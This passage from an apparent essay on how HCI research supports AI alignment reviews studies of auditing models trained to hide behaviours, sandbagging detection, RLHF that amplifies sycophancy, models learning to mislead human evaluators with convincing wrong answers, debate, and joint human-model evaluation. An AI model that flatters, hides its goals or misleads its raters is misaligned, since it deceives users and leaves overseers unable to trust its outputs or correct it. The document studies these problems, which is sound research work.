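An auditor is also a user, and can run into Norman's gulf of evaluation. In the sandbagging contest, one method of reading the models' internal activity correctly flagged a model that was sandbagging. The method also raised false alarms, and its results were hard to read and calibrate, so the team found them difficult to trust. Better displays might have made the results easier to read, but they wouldn't have removed the false alarms.

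In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference such support can make. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With any of three techniques for drawing out hidden information, its success rate stayed at about 35%. When a second model wrote many varied inputs for the same techniques and returned all the results together, the success rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

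The techniques were already useful, but the auditor needed help to use them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditors may also underuse a good tool, fail to separate its signal from noise, or see the evidence without forming a hypothesis from it. HCI researchers have long studied problems like these in people. However, the auditor here was a language model, so human auditors might gain more or less from the same support. The gains also largely disappeared on the models that were hardest to audit. For those models, researchers will need better ways of examining the model as well as better tools for the auditor.

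### Agents that seek help

HCI researchers could also design agents that ask for help in unfamiliar situations, but an agent that asks only when it is uncertain would not have asked in the coin example. An agent that has learnt to move right is not uncertain about what to do when the coin is in the middle of the level. Something other than its goal has to detect that the situation differs from training, for instance a separate check that pauses the agent whenever the coin is somewhere new. Building that check is model research, but deciding how different a situation must be to justify a pause, and showing a person what has changed so that they can answer quickly, are HCI problems like those *Morae* studied.

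Suppose the booking software pauses after every failed payment, and a traveller answers, "Use the other company account." That booking will go well, and the pause has prevented one bad payment and revealed a situation in which the two goals differ. But it hasn't changed the agent's goal, so the agent may still buy a non-refundable ticket next week if the check misses the change in fares.

To remove the goal, the developers would have to retrain the agent on such situations, using the travellers' answers, much as Langosco and colleagues added randomly placed coins to their agent's training. They would then have to test the agent in situations outside the new training data, preferably ones it couldn't recognise as tests. The interface can collect the answers but can't retrain the agent. If the travellers misunderstood the agent's questions, the retrained agent would learn their mistake.

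## Human misjudgements that become training signals

Anyone who retrains a booking agent on travellers' answers assumes that the answers are right, and RLHF depends on the same assumption about raters' choices. If most raters make the same mistake, the reward model will learn it from their choices, and the trained model will probably make it too. HCI researchers can discover such a mistake, but it takes alignment researchers to change the training, and they can correct the mistake only if they know what the raters got wrong.

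### From a vote to a habit

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot, "This fare is refundable, isn't it?" It is not. The model drafts two replies. One is "Yes, it's fully refundable." The other is "I'm not certain, but I think you would only get the taxes back." The raters can't see the fare conditions, and 70 out of 100 prefer the first reply. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts a difference between two scores into a share of raters. If $\hat r_w$ is the score of the wrong reply and $\hat r_c$ the score of the correct one, then

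$$P(\text{a rater prefers the wrong reply})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r_w-\hat r_c)}}$$

To predict a share of 70%, the reward model must score the wrong reply higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The votes don't record why the raters chose it. They may have liked its certainty, or that it agreed with the traveller. The reward model must also score replies to questions that no rater has seen. Without the fare conditions it can use only the wording, so it will probably score replies that sound sure higher, replies that agree with the user higher, or both.

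The developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, usually with a limit on how far it can move from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an ideal version of this training. For two replies, their result becomes

$$\frac{\pi(\text{wrong})}{\pi(\text{correct})}=\frac{\pi_0(\text{wrong})}{\pi_0(\text{correct})}\times e^{\beta(\hat r_w-\hat r_c)}$$

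where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\pi$ is the model afterwards, and a larger $\beta$ means stronger training. If the chatbot originally gave the wrong reply 30% of the time, it will give it 50% of the time with $\beta=1$, 70% with $\beta=2$ and 84% with $\beta=3$. In the last case, the model chooses the wrong reply more often than the raters did.

Hiring more raters would not help, because even 10,000 of them would only give the developers a more precise estimate of the same 70%. Random mistakes do much less harm. Raters who guessed would split about evenly, so the two scores would be nearly equal and training would hardly change the model. The risk is also fairly low if the model rarely gives the wrong reply to begin with. If it did so only 0.1% of the time, training with $\beta=2$ would raise that to about 0.5%.

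Training can also remove the mistakes that raters notice and leave the ones they don't. Imagine that half of a model's replies correct a false claim, and the other half agree with it, split equally among ten different replies. Raters prefer each of nine agreeing replies to the correction by 60 to 40, but reject the tenth, which is absurd, by 99 to 1. The average score for agreeing is then slightly below the score for the correction, so very light training makes the model agree a little less. But with stronger training, at $\beta=1$, the absurd reply almost disappears, the nine plausible ones become more common, and the model's rate of agreement rises from 50% to 57%. A team that tested the model only after light training would expect further training to reduce agreement.

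### When raters reward agreement

Shapira and colleagues also tested how often real reward models favour sycophancy. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, who either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

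The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on prompts where the scores favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. More often than not, the reward models gave truthful responses the higher scores. However, the researchers told the model whether to agree with the user or correct them when generating the scored responses, so those responses may differ from what it would write without that instruction.

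*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, examines what such agreement does to users. The researchers tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and other descriptions of people's behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

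The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one of them, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. After eight rounds of chat, those with the endorsing AI felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants read replies about an imagined conflict. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human made a significant difference to these effects.

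Participants in all three experiments rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher. A company that trained a model on such ratings would be training it for sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model this way, but Shapira and colleagues cite reports that attribute a decline in a deployed model's behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term preferences.

The study can't show how much of the difference came from the endorsement and how much from the disapproval, because it had no neutral group. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as mild approval. The experiments also measured intentions after a single conversation, and only in the United States.

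In the live chats, each user rated a reply that judged the user's own behaviour. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings makes models more sycophantic than training on independent ratings would, because raters who share the user's mistake will favour a reply that repeats it. They haven't tested this, but HCI researchers could do so fairly cheaply by showing the same conversations to outsiders and comparing the ratings. If the conjecture is right, developers should be wary of training on users' thumbs-up ratings.

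### Better at the task or better at convincing?

In the fare example, the raters lacked the information to judge the answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when people have the information but little time. Some of their models answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for their choice. Others wrote programs to solve coding problems.

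The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers for the questions and gave them three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

Wen and colleagues trained each question-answering model with one of two reward models, a general one built from the preferences of ordinary chatbot users and a task-specific one built from people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for a problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

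| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. With the task-specific reward, evaluators made more errors than they would have by guessing at random. They hadn't become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards. The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass all of an evaluator's tests.

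These results need a large qualification. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages. A model that can't find the right answer, and gets no extra reward for giving it, can increase its reward only by sounding convincing. When the researchers repeated the training with the original flaws, the model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, A or B.

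They then repeated the training for the general reward with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward model's scores rose. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, it learnt little, though its accuracy still didn't fall as the scores rose. So cutting the passages wasn't enough on its own to produce the original finding.

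The critics found that about 30–35% of the programming prompts were cut short too, but they didn't rerun the programming experiment, repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward. The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. But the critics say those judges had other help in deciding whether an argument was correct.

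The evaluators did approve more wrong outputs after training, so the study is still good evidence that optimisation can produce convincing errors, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does so. In a further test by Wen and colleagues, models trained on a reward for actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less. Both teams' results suggest that the most important factor is whether true answers reliably earn a higher reward than false ones. Supplying the passage was enough to achieve this here, but no passage can settle whether a long research plan is sound.

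### Irving and Askell's agenda

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asked what to do when people can't judge an answer directly. They started from the view that human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so developers have to ask people many questions about which actions or outcomes are better and train a system on the replies. Even with perfect machine learning, the system could only be as good as those replies.

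People answer badly because they have biases, lack specialist knowledge, or face questions that take more thought than anyone can give them. The right answer can also depend on the customs of a community unfamiliar to the person answering. Irving and Askell suggested aiming for the answer a person would give without these limitations, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They admitted that real people may not have stable values underneath their mistakes. How close a method comes to this ideal depends on facts about human reasoning, so they argued that researchers have to run experiments on people.

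They discussed debate in the most detail. Two AI systems, trained to win, propose different answers to a question and take turns arguing, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. In their example, one recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other in Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the argument and doesn't need to think of passports independently. Skilled debaters would also avoid claims they expected the opponent to refute, so even a short debate would reflect many objections that nobody raised.

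The hope behind debate is that telling the truth is the best way to win, but this depends on the judge. A judge who gives up a prejudice when someone points it out can reach better answers through debate than alone. If the judge enjoys hearing the prejudice confirmed, the debaters will learn to confirm it. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they didn't know whether people are above that threshold.

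AI systems in 2019 couldn't argue about realistic questions in ordinary language. Irving and Askell therefore proposed replacing the AI debaters with people, one honest and one lying. HCI researchers already used a similar method, called Wizard of Oz, in which a person secretly plays the part of the machine. In the debate experiments, however, the judges would know that the debaters were people. Social scientists could run such experiments without machine learning, and alignment researchers would learn early if a method was hopeless.

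A useful debate experiment is hard to design. The experimenters must know the right answer, the judge must not, and the wrong answer must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge still needs some facts to check. Neither debater should be able to write out a complete proof within the time limit. The judge must not be able to spot a liar by tone of voice or hesitation, because an AI might show no such signs.

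"AI safety via debate" describes informal trials in which two debaters argued opposing answers before a judge. In one game, the debaters argued about whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could see only a single pixel chosen by each side. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. But a judge could ruin the game by asking both sides to list details for 15 seconds, which is hard for a human liar. In a debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest expert never noticed. In a second debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest side. These trials involved very few people, so they are weak evidence of how well debate works.

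Irving and Askell also asked whether researchers could identify unusually good judges, train ordinary ones or combine them in teams, and whether skill at judging one subject carries over to others. The main weakness of their agenda, which they recognised, is that an experiment needs debaters who lie as well as possible, because an inexperienced liar makes debate look safer than it is.

### What became of it

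Language models can now debate, so the original reason for using human debaters has largely gone, but the questions about judges remain. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), later studies found that debate helps only when the debaters know things the judge doesn't. The paper also describes an AI code critic that did better than individual people, but people who used it did no better than the critic alone.

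Jain and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, describe getting better reasoning from a rater as fundamentally an HCI problem. In their experiment, human raters and an AI fact-checker with a search engine both checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of the human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's answer for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

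Giving the raters only search results and quotations for those 280 sentences raised it further, to 91.3%. Raters who also saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on the AI too much. As raters became more practised, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made their ratings worse. A rating interface that helps at first may therefore need replacing as raters gain experience.

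The gains have been smaller elsewhere. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgements improved on the AI alone by only 0.4 points. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,957 items from eight datasets, on subjects such as unsafe plans and deceptive answers. Groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. None of the methods for choosing between them came close to that, and on average even the best did slightly worse than the more accurate source alone.

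Raters who had help from the AI made mistakes more like the AI's. In one condition, raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. Their overall accuracy was 61.7%, almost the same as that of unaided raters. Sonnet was wrong on 347 of every 1,000 items. Unaided raters got 127 of those right, while raters who saw the candidate answers got only about 71 right. The aided raters made up for most of this by getting about 48 more of Sonnet's correct items right. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove that the assistance caused the change.

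This would be a bad exchange for training, because a label that repeats what the AI already believes adds little, and the 56 lost corrections are the ones a model could have learnt from. Someone who judged the rating interface by overall accuracy would miss this almost entirely. The results may differ partly because Jain's best interface provided evidence, whereas this one provided answers and had no search engine.

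### Who does what

HCI researchers and psychologists are best placed to study the raters' errors. In the fare example, they could vary how certain the reply sounds separately from whether it agrees with the traveller, and find out which one raters reward. They could also look for errors unrelated to the replies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit preference data for shifts in the rater's state.

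Designing the rating task requires both HCI and alignment researchers. An HCI researcher might show raters the fare conditions, after which 70 out of 100 choose the hesitant, correct reply. But if the reward model never receives the conditions, it may learn only that people prefer hesitant replies, and the chatbot will then hedge about fares that are refundable. Somebody who knows the training code has to check that the reward model receives the information the raters used. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward model did not receive that information.

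Alignment researchers change the training objective. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim, and calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the fare example, this penalty is 0.85, the amount by which the raters favoured the wrong reply.

| Wrong replies after training (invented; 30% before) | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=2$ |
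|---|---|---|
| No repair | 50% | 70% |
| Penalty for agreeing with a false claim | 30% | 30% |
| Raters and reward model see the fare conditions | 16% | 7% |

The penalty prevents the chatbot from getting worse, while better ratings improve it, which favours fixing the ratings where someone can supply the missing facts. Where nobody can, the penalty may be better, but it requires reliably detecting both that the model agrees with a claim and that the claim is false. A model could also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses, such as through what it emphasises. Shapira and colleagues haven't yet tested their minimal penalty in training, although they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

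Zhong writes that HCI researchers improve the raters' set-up, while alignment researchers worry about models that learn to win high ratings. He expects the second problem to grow, because a more capable model probably has more ways to impress people. He suggests studying whether developers can train models to write answers whose mistakes are easier to find.

The alignment researchers' worry affects how HCI researchers should test a rating interface. Using the same interface, the programming evaluators approved 29.6% of the wrong programs before the model was trained and 47.9% afterwards. Even if the flaws in that experiment exaggerated the increase, an error rate measured on the old model's outputs may underestimate the rate for the new one. The HCI researchers would have to test the interface again on the trained model's outputs, with raters who haven't seen the questions before, and the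 alignment researchers would have to give them that model before release.

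## Building an evaluation that tests model and user together

Suppose a booking agent makes a mistake in 2% of bookings and its users fail to notice 40% of the mistakes. In 10,000 bookings, it makes 200 mistakes and 80 get past the user. The developers then retrain the agent and halve its error rate to 1%, but users miss 90% of the mistakes that remain. The agent now makes only 100 mistakes, and 90 of them get past the user. (All the numbers are invented.) The miss rate is the share of a model's errors that the user fails to notice, and in the simplest case

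$$\text{harm}=\text{error rate}\times\text{miss rate}$$

| | Error rate | Miss rate | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Retrained model | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |

This can happen even if users have not become lazier. Retraining may mostly have removed mistakes they would have caught anyway, such as booking a flight for the wrong date. Retraining reduces harm only if the miss rate stays below 80%.

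A model-only evaluation, which tests the model's outputs or actions with no human participant, would show that the agent had become twice as reliable. Multiplying the new error rate by the miss rate from an earlier user study gives 0.4%, less than half the true figure. To find the problem, researchers need a joint evaluation, which measures the model's behaviour and the participants' responses to it in the same study.

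### What static tests leave out

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, criticise the usual safety tests more broadly, calling them static. Most examine one response to one prompt, but harm can build up from responses that each look harmless, or appear only after several turns. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every day for months may begin to feel and decide differently, even though every reply would pass a safety test.

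Static tests treat all users as alike, although people differ in expertise and emotional state, and models adapt to the person they seem to be talking to. The tests also measure a model's output rather than its effect on people. Software can detect manipulative language in a reply, but researchers have to study the user to find out whether that language changed a decision.

A test in which participants rate single replies is static even though it involves people, and an automated test can be interactive if its simulated user adapts to the model. A study that showed each traveller one booking would measure a miss rate, but it wouldn't show whether travellers stop reading after the twentieth booking.

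The critique is convincing for harms that arise through interaction, but some failures don't depend on a user's response. If an agent breaks into another organisation's system, evaluators can confirm it from the logs alone. Ibrahim and colleagues also accept that once experiments on people have linked a model's behaviour to an effect, a static test for that behaviour can serve as a cheap substitute for further experiments. But retraining may break that link, as in the booking example, where the error rate halved and the harm increased.

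### The procedure

A joint evaluation has eight steps:

1. Name the harm and who suffers it.
2. Choose an outcome that measures it.
3. Run the model alone many times to find out how often it fails, and how.
4. Select cases for participants from those failures, or plant errors if there are too few.
5. Recruit people who resemble the users at risk.
6. Randomly assign them to combinations of model and interface, as in the crossed experiment.
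7. If the harm builds up, follow the same people over time.
8. Report the model's errors and the users' responses separately.

The harm should be specific enough for two observers to agree on whether it happened. "Users trust the agent too much" is too vague, but "the traveller pays for a non-refundable fare without knowing it" would do. The person harmed may not be the user. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a biased model and makes a discriminatory hiring decision. A user satisfaction survey would miss the harm to the applicant.

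They recommend tracing the expected path from the model's behaviour to its effect on people, because this shows what to vary and what to measure. In the fare example, the agent's message might omit the conditions, and the traveller might not open the itinerary before the 24 hours for free cancellation run out. Researchers can vary the message, log whether the traveller opens the itinerary, and count the cancellations.

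They also have to decide in advance what counts as noticing. If 60 of 100 participants say afterwards that the fare looked odd, but only 35 stopped the booking, the miss rate is either 40% or 65%. The second figure measures the harm better, since noticing an odd fare doesn't save any money unless the user stops the booking.

### Screening the model alone

Human sessions are too few to rule out rare failures. If a model fails at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent sessions is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

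$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 human sessions pass without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. If 30,000 model-only runs pass without one, the upper limit is about 0.01%. For a service that handles a million bookings a year, these limits correspond to about 10,000 and 100 failures a year.

The lower limit holds only under test conditions. The runs cover situations that somebody thought of, and the model may have recognised some of them as tests. The runs may also be less independent than they look. If the team repeated 300 scenarios 100 times each to get its 30,000 runs, and the failure depends on the scenario, then they are hardly better evidence than 300 runs would be. Human sessions give a weaker limit, but people bring misunderstandings and odd requests that scripts don't contain.

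Model-only runs are therefore best for finding failures, which the researchers can then show to participants in an enriched set, which has a higher error rate than ordinary use. The retrained agent makes mistakes in 1% of bookings, so showing participants 400 mistakes at that rate would take 40,000 bookings, or 4,000 participants making ten each. If 30% of the bookings in the test contain a mistake, about 130 participants are enough.

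### Reweighting an enriched set

Suppose 30,000 runs of the retrained agent produced 300 mistakes. Thirty were blatant, such as a wrong date, and 270 were subtle, such as a message that didn't mention that the fare was non-refundable. To measure reliably how often people miss each kind, the team shows participants equal numbers of both. Participants miss 45% of the blatant mistakes and 95% of the subtle ones.

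The plain average is a miss rate of 70%. Multiplied by the 1% error rate, it gives a harm of 0.7%, which makes the retrained agent look better than the old one. But blatant mistakes were half of those in the test and only a tenth of those the agent made. The correct calculation gives each kind its natural frequency:

$$H=\sum_k e_k m_k$$

Here $H$ is the harm, $e_k$ is how often mistakes of kind $k$ occurred in the model-only runs, and $m_k$ is the share of them that participants missed. The result is $0.1\%\times45\%+0.9\%\times95\%=0.9\%$, so retraining hasn't helped. If some kinds of mistake are more serious for users than others, the team can multiply each term by a severity weight.

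False alarms need the same treatment. Suppose participants wrongly stop 5% of correct bookings. That is 3.5 false alarms per 100 bookings in a test where 70 are correct, but almost 5 in ordinary use, where nearly all are correct. An enriched test therefore understates the harm done by an interface that makes people suspicious.

Reweighting corrects for the mix of cases but not for how carefully people check them. Someone who sees a mistake in every third booking will probably check more carefully than someone who sees one in a hundred, so the true miss rate is likely to be higher than the measured one. The team could test this by showing another group mistakes in only 5% of bookings. If that group misses a larger share of them, the miss rate at 1% is probably higher still.

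If the screening finds no failures, researchers can plant some, for example by editing the agent's messages. Planted errors show how well people notice errors of that kind, but not how often the model makes them. If participants miss 90% of the planted errors and 30,000 screening runs contained no real ones, the harm rate is at most about 0.009%, again only under test conditions. Recorded mistakes are better where they exist, because invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than the model's own.

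### Consent and debriefing

Deliberately showing people errors misleads them for a while, so an ethics board should review the plan before recruitment begins. Participants can't know which bookings contain errors, or there would be nothing to measure. But the consent form can still warn them that the AI makes mistakes and that the researchers may have added some. The warning will probably make people more careful than they are at home. A team that wants to leave it out should have to convince the board that the risk is small and that a study with the warning could not answer the question.

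Either way, participants need to learn the truth afterwards, because someone who leaves wrongly believing that a fare is refundable may later act on that belief. Ibrahim and colleagues advise AI researchers to borrow practices for training, debriefing and feedback from fields with more experience of studying harm. In the booking study, a good debriefing would point out the errors each person saw, correct them, and let the person withdraw their data. Planted errors should also never lead to a real purchase.

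Debriefing may not be enough for more personal harms. In the experiments on sycophancy, people who discussed a real conflict with an AI that endorsed their views became less willing to repair the relationship, and debriefing might not reverse this. For vulnerable groups, such as young people or users with mental health problems, Ibrahim and colleagues see promise in simulating the user with a language model.

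### Simulated users

Simulated users also save money and let researchers repeat the same test on every new version of a model. According to Bo and colleagues, research on AI safety and ethics studies people less often than it uses other methods, including simulations of human reactions. Whether simulated users can replace human participants depends on how closely they behave like them. Two research groups have checked this using τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent changes orders or flights and software checks the resulting database.

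Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated user with 451 real people on all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people, compared with each other, scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative, gave complete information too early and rated the agents too favourably. Agents also succeeded more often with simulators than with people. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

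When the agent made an error, the simulators tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. This matters because a miss rate measures how users react to errors.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same agent and changed only the model that played the user. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, on which the agent averaged 50% with a simulated user. With human participants in the United States, it averaged 45.2% on the same tasks.

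The averages are fairly close only because large errors cancelled out. On tasks the agent had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Chance may explain some of the difference, because the researchers sorted the tasks using just five simulated runs each, and a task the agent fails five times isn't necessarily impossible.

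Simulation also hid a difference between users. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second, so a developer who relied on them would have had less accurate results for the group the agent served worse.

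Participants in both studies played customers from written instructions, and real customers may differ from simulators even more. A simulator can also pass the available checks and still give misleading results. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested three sets of checks on a simulator altered to give one agent more favourable feedback. None detected the change, although it shifted the agents' scores and ranks.

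A team can reasonably use simulated users to screen the model and rehearse the study. Before using them to estimate how often people miss errors, the team should show the same errors to people and to the simulator, and check whether the miss rates agree for each model and each kind of error. If the team is choosing between two models, the rates need to agree for both.

### Recruiting and randomising people

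Much of what researchers know about running such experiments comes from human uplift studies, which measure how access to AI changes people's performance on a task. These studies share many of the difficulties of a joint evaluation, although they usually compare people with and without AI rather than comparing models and interfaces.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts with experience of these studies. One had used law students to study legal work because practising lawyers cost too much. Several were concerned that participants differ in their skill with AI. Researchers can measure this skill beforehand and balance it between groups, and some studies train everyone first. But in a study of miss rates, training might make participants better at checking than the customers they represent.

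Participants' motivation also matters. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, warns that proper incentives can dramatically affect performance. A participant booking an imaginary trip loses nothing by choosing a non-refundable fare. Paying a bonus for each booking that meets the instructions would make the test more realistic.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most careful uplift trials. The researchers randomly assigned 153 laboratory novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants worked on laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An ethics board approved the protocol, and all participants gave written consent. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff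 who assessed the work didn't know who had used AI.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference isn't significant, but this is weak evidence that AI had no effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With only nine successes, the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. A larger pilot might have revealed how hard the tasks were.

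Researchers disagree about how to respond to this problem. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes from trial runs with volunteers that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour, and that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for these studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance threshold for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting an effect then takes about 70% more participants. Watching a dozen people use a booking agent may well explain why they miss an error, but someone choosing between two repairs also needs to know how many errors each one prevents, and a dozen people are too few to measure that.

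### Models that change during the study

Four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial, according to METR (2026). Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as the three chosen companies released them, so the trial measured access to a changing set of models. They published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and caution that newer models and more experienced users may produce different results.

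In a post on METR's site, one of the trial's senior authors proposes running such trials about twice a year. Developers would use the results to check whether the faster tests they can repeat for every release still predict what happens with people. The author admits that this works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable.

A model can also change without getting a new name. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests after an update. The comparison between groups is still fair if an update reaches every participant at the same time, although the system has changed during the study, but it may be wrong if the update reaches one group more than another. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version for the whole study, which requires the vendor's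 cooperation if the team rents the model. The team could instead show everyone recorded bookings, which can't change, but then participants couldn't correct the agent or ask it anything, and the test would be static again.

Participants can also undermine the comparison if those in the group without AI use it at home. Paskov and colleagues report that some experts suggest an amnesty at the end of a study, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty and the researchers can exclude their data.

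### Harm that builds up over time

Chen and colleagues provide a way to describe long use mathematically. They write an interaction between a person and an AI as a trajectory

$$\tau=(x_1,a_1^H,a_1^{AI},\ x_2,a_2^H,a_2^{AI},\ \ldots,\ x_T,a_T^H,a_T^{AI})$$

where $x_t$ is the situation as it appears at step $t$, $a_t^H$ is what the person does, $a_t^{AI}$ is what the AI does, and $T$ is the number of steps. The actions also depend on things that others may be unable to observe, such as the person's goals and beliefs. Their training objective, the one that would favour useful clarifying questions, is to choose the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the average total reward $J(\theta)$ is as high as possible:

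$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_1+r_2+\cdots+r_T\right]\quad\text{with}\quad r_t=r^*(x_t,a_t^H,a_t^{AI};\tau_{<t})$$

Here $\tau_{<t}$ is everything that happened before step $t$, $r^*$ gives the true value of a step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the trajectories that people and the model produce together. Nobody can observe $r^*$, so an evaluation has to use the outcome chosen in the second step of the procedure instead.

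They also define complementarity, which means that the person and the AI achieve more together than either would alone:

$$r^*(x_t,a_t^H,a_t^{AI};\tau_{<t})>\max\left(r^*(x_t,a_t^H,\emptyset;\tau_{<t}),\ r^*(x_t,\emptyset,a_t^{AI};\tau_{<t})\right)$$

The symbol $\emptyset$ means that either the person or the AI does nothing. Testing the condition requires comparing people alone, the AI alone, and both together. The condition as written applies to a single step, so a clarifying question would often fail it, because asking takes time now and helps only later. Evaluators would do better to compare the totals for a whole task.

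The condition can also mislead over long periods, because the person's performance alone depends on the history $\tau_{<t}$. Suppose travellers choose a suitable fare 81% of the time alone, the agent 73%, and the two together 80%, which is not complementarity. After a year of leaving the checking to the agent, the travellers choose a suitable fare only 65% of the time alone, and the two together 76%. The condition now holds, although the joint result is worse than before. A long study should therefore also compare its participants with people who haven't used the agent.

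Such studies are difficult to run, partly because the model is more likely to change during a longer study. One expert suggested to Paskov and colleagues that researchers use product launches, since companies often introduce features in stages. If a company randomly assigns some users to get the booking agent in March and others to get it in September, researchers can compare the two groups over the months between. Chat logs cover far more people, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that they raise privacy concerns and may not reveal causes.

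A good total doesn't prove that users were well informed. Chen and colleagues discuss the objection that a model rewarded for long-run results might learn to manage its users, for instance by withholding information to make them more sceptical. They see this as a reason for more research, and it also gives evaluators a reason to check what the model told people as well as how the bookings turned out.

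### Reporting errors and responses separately

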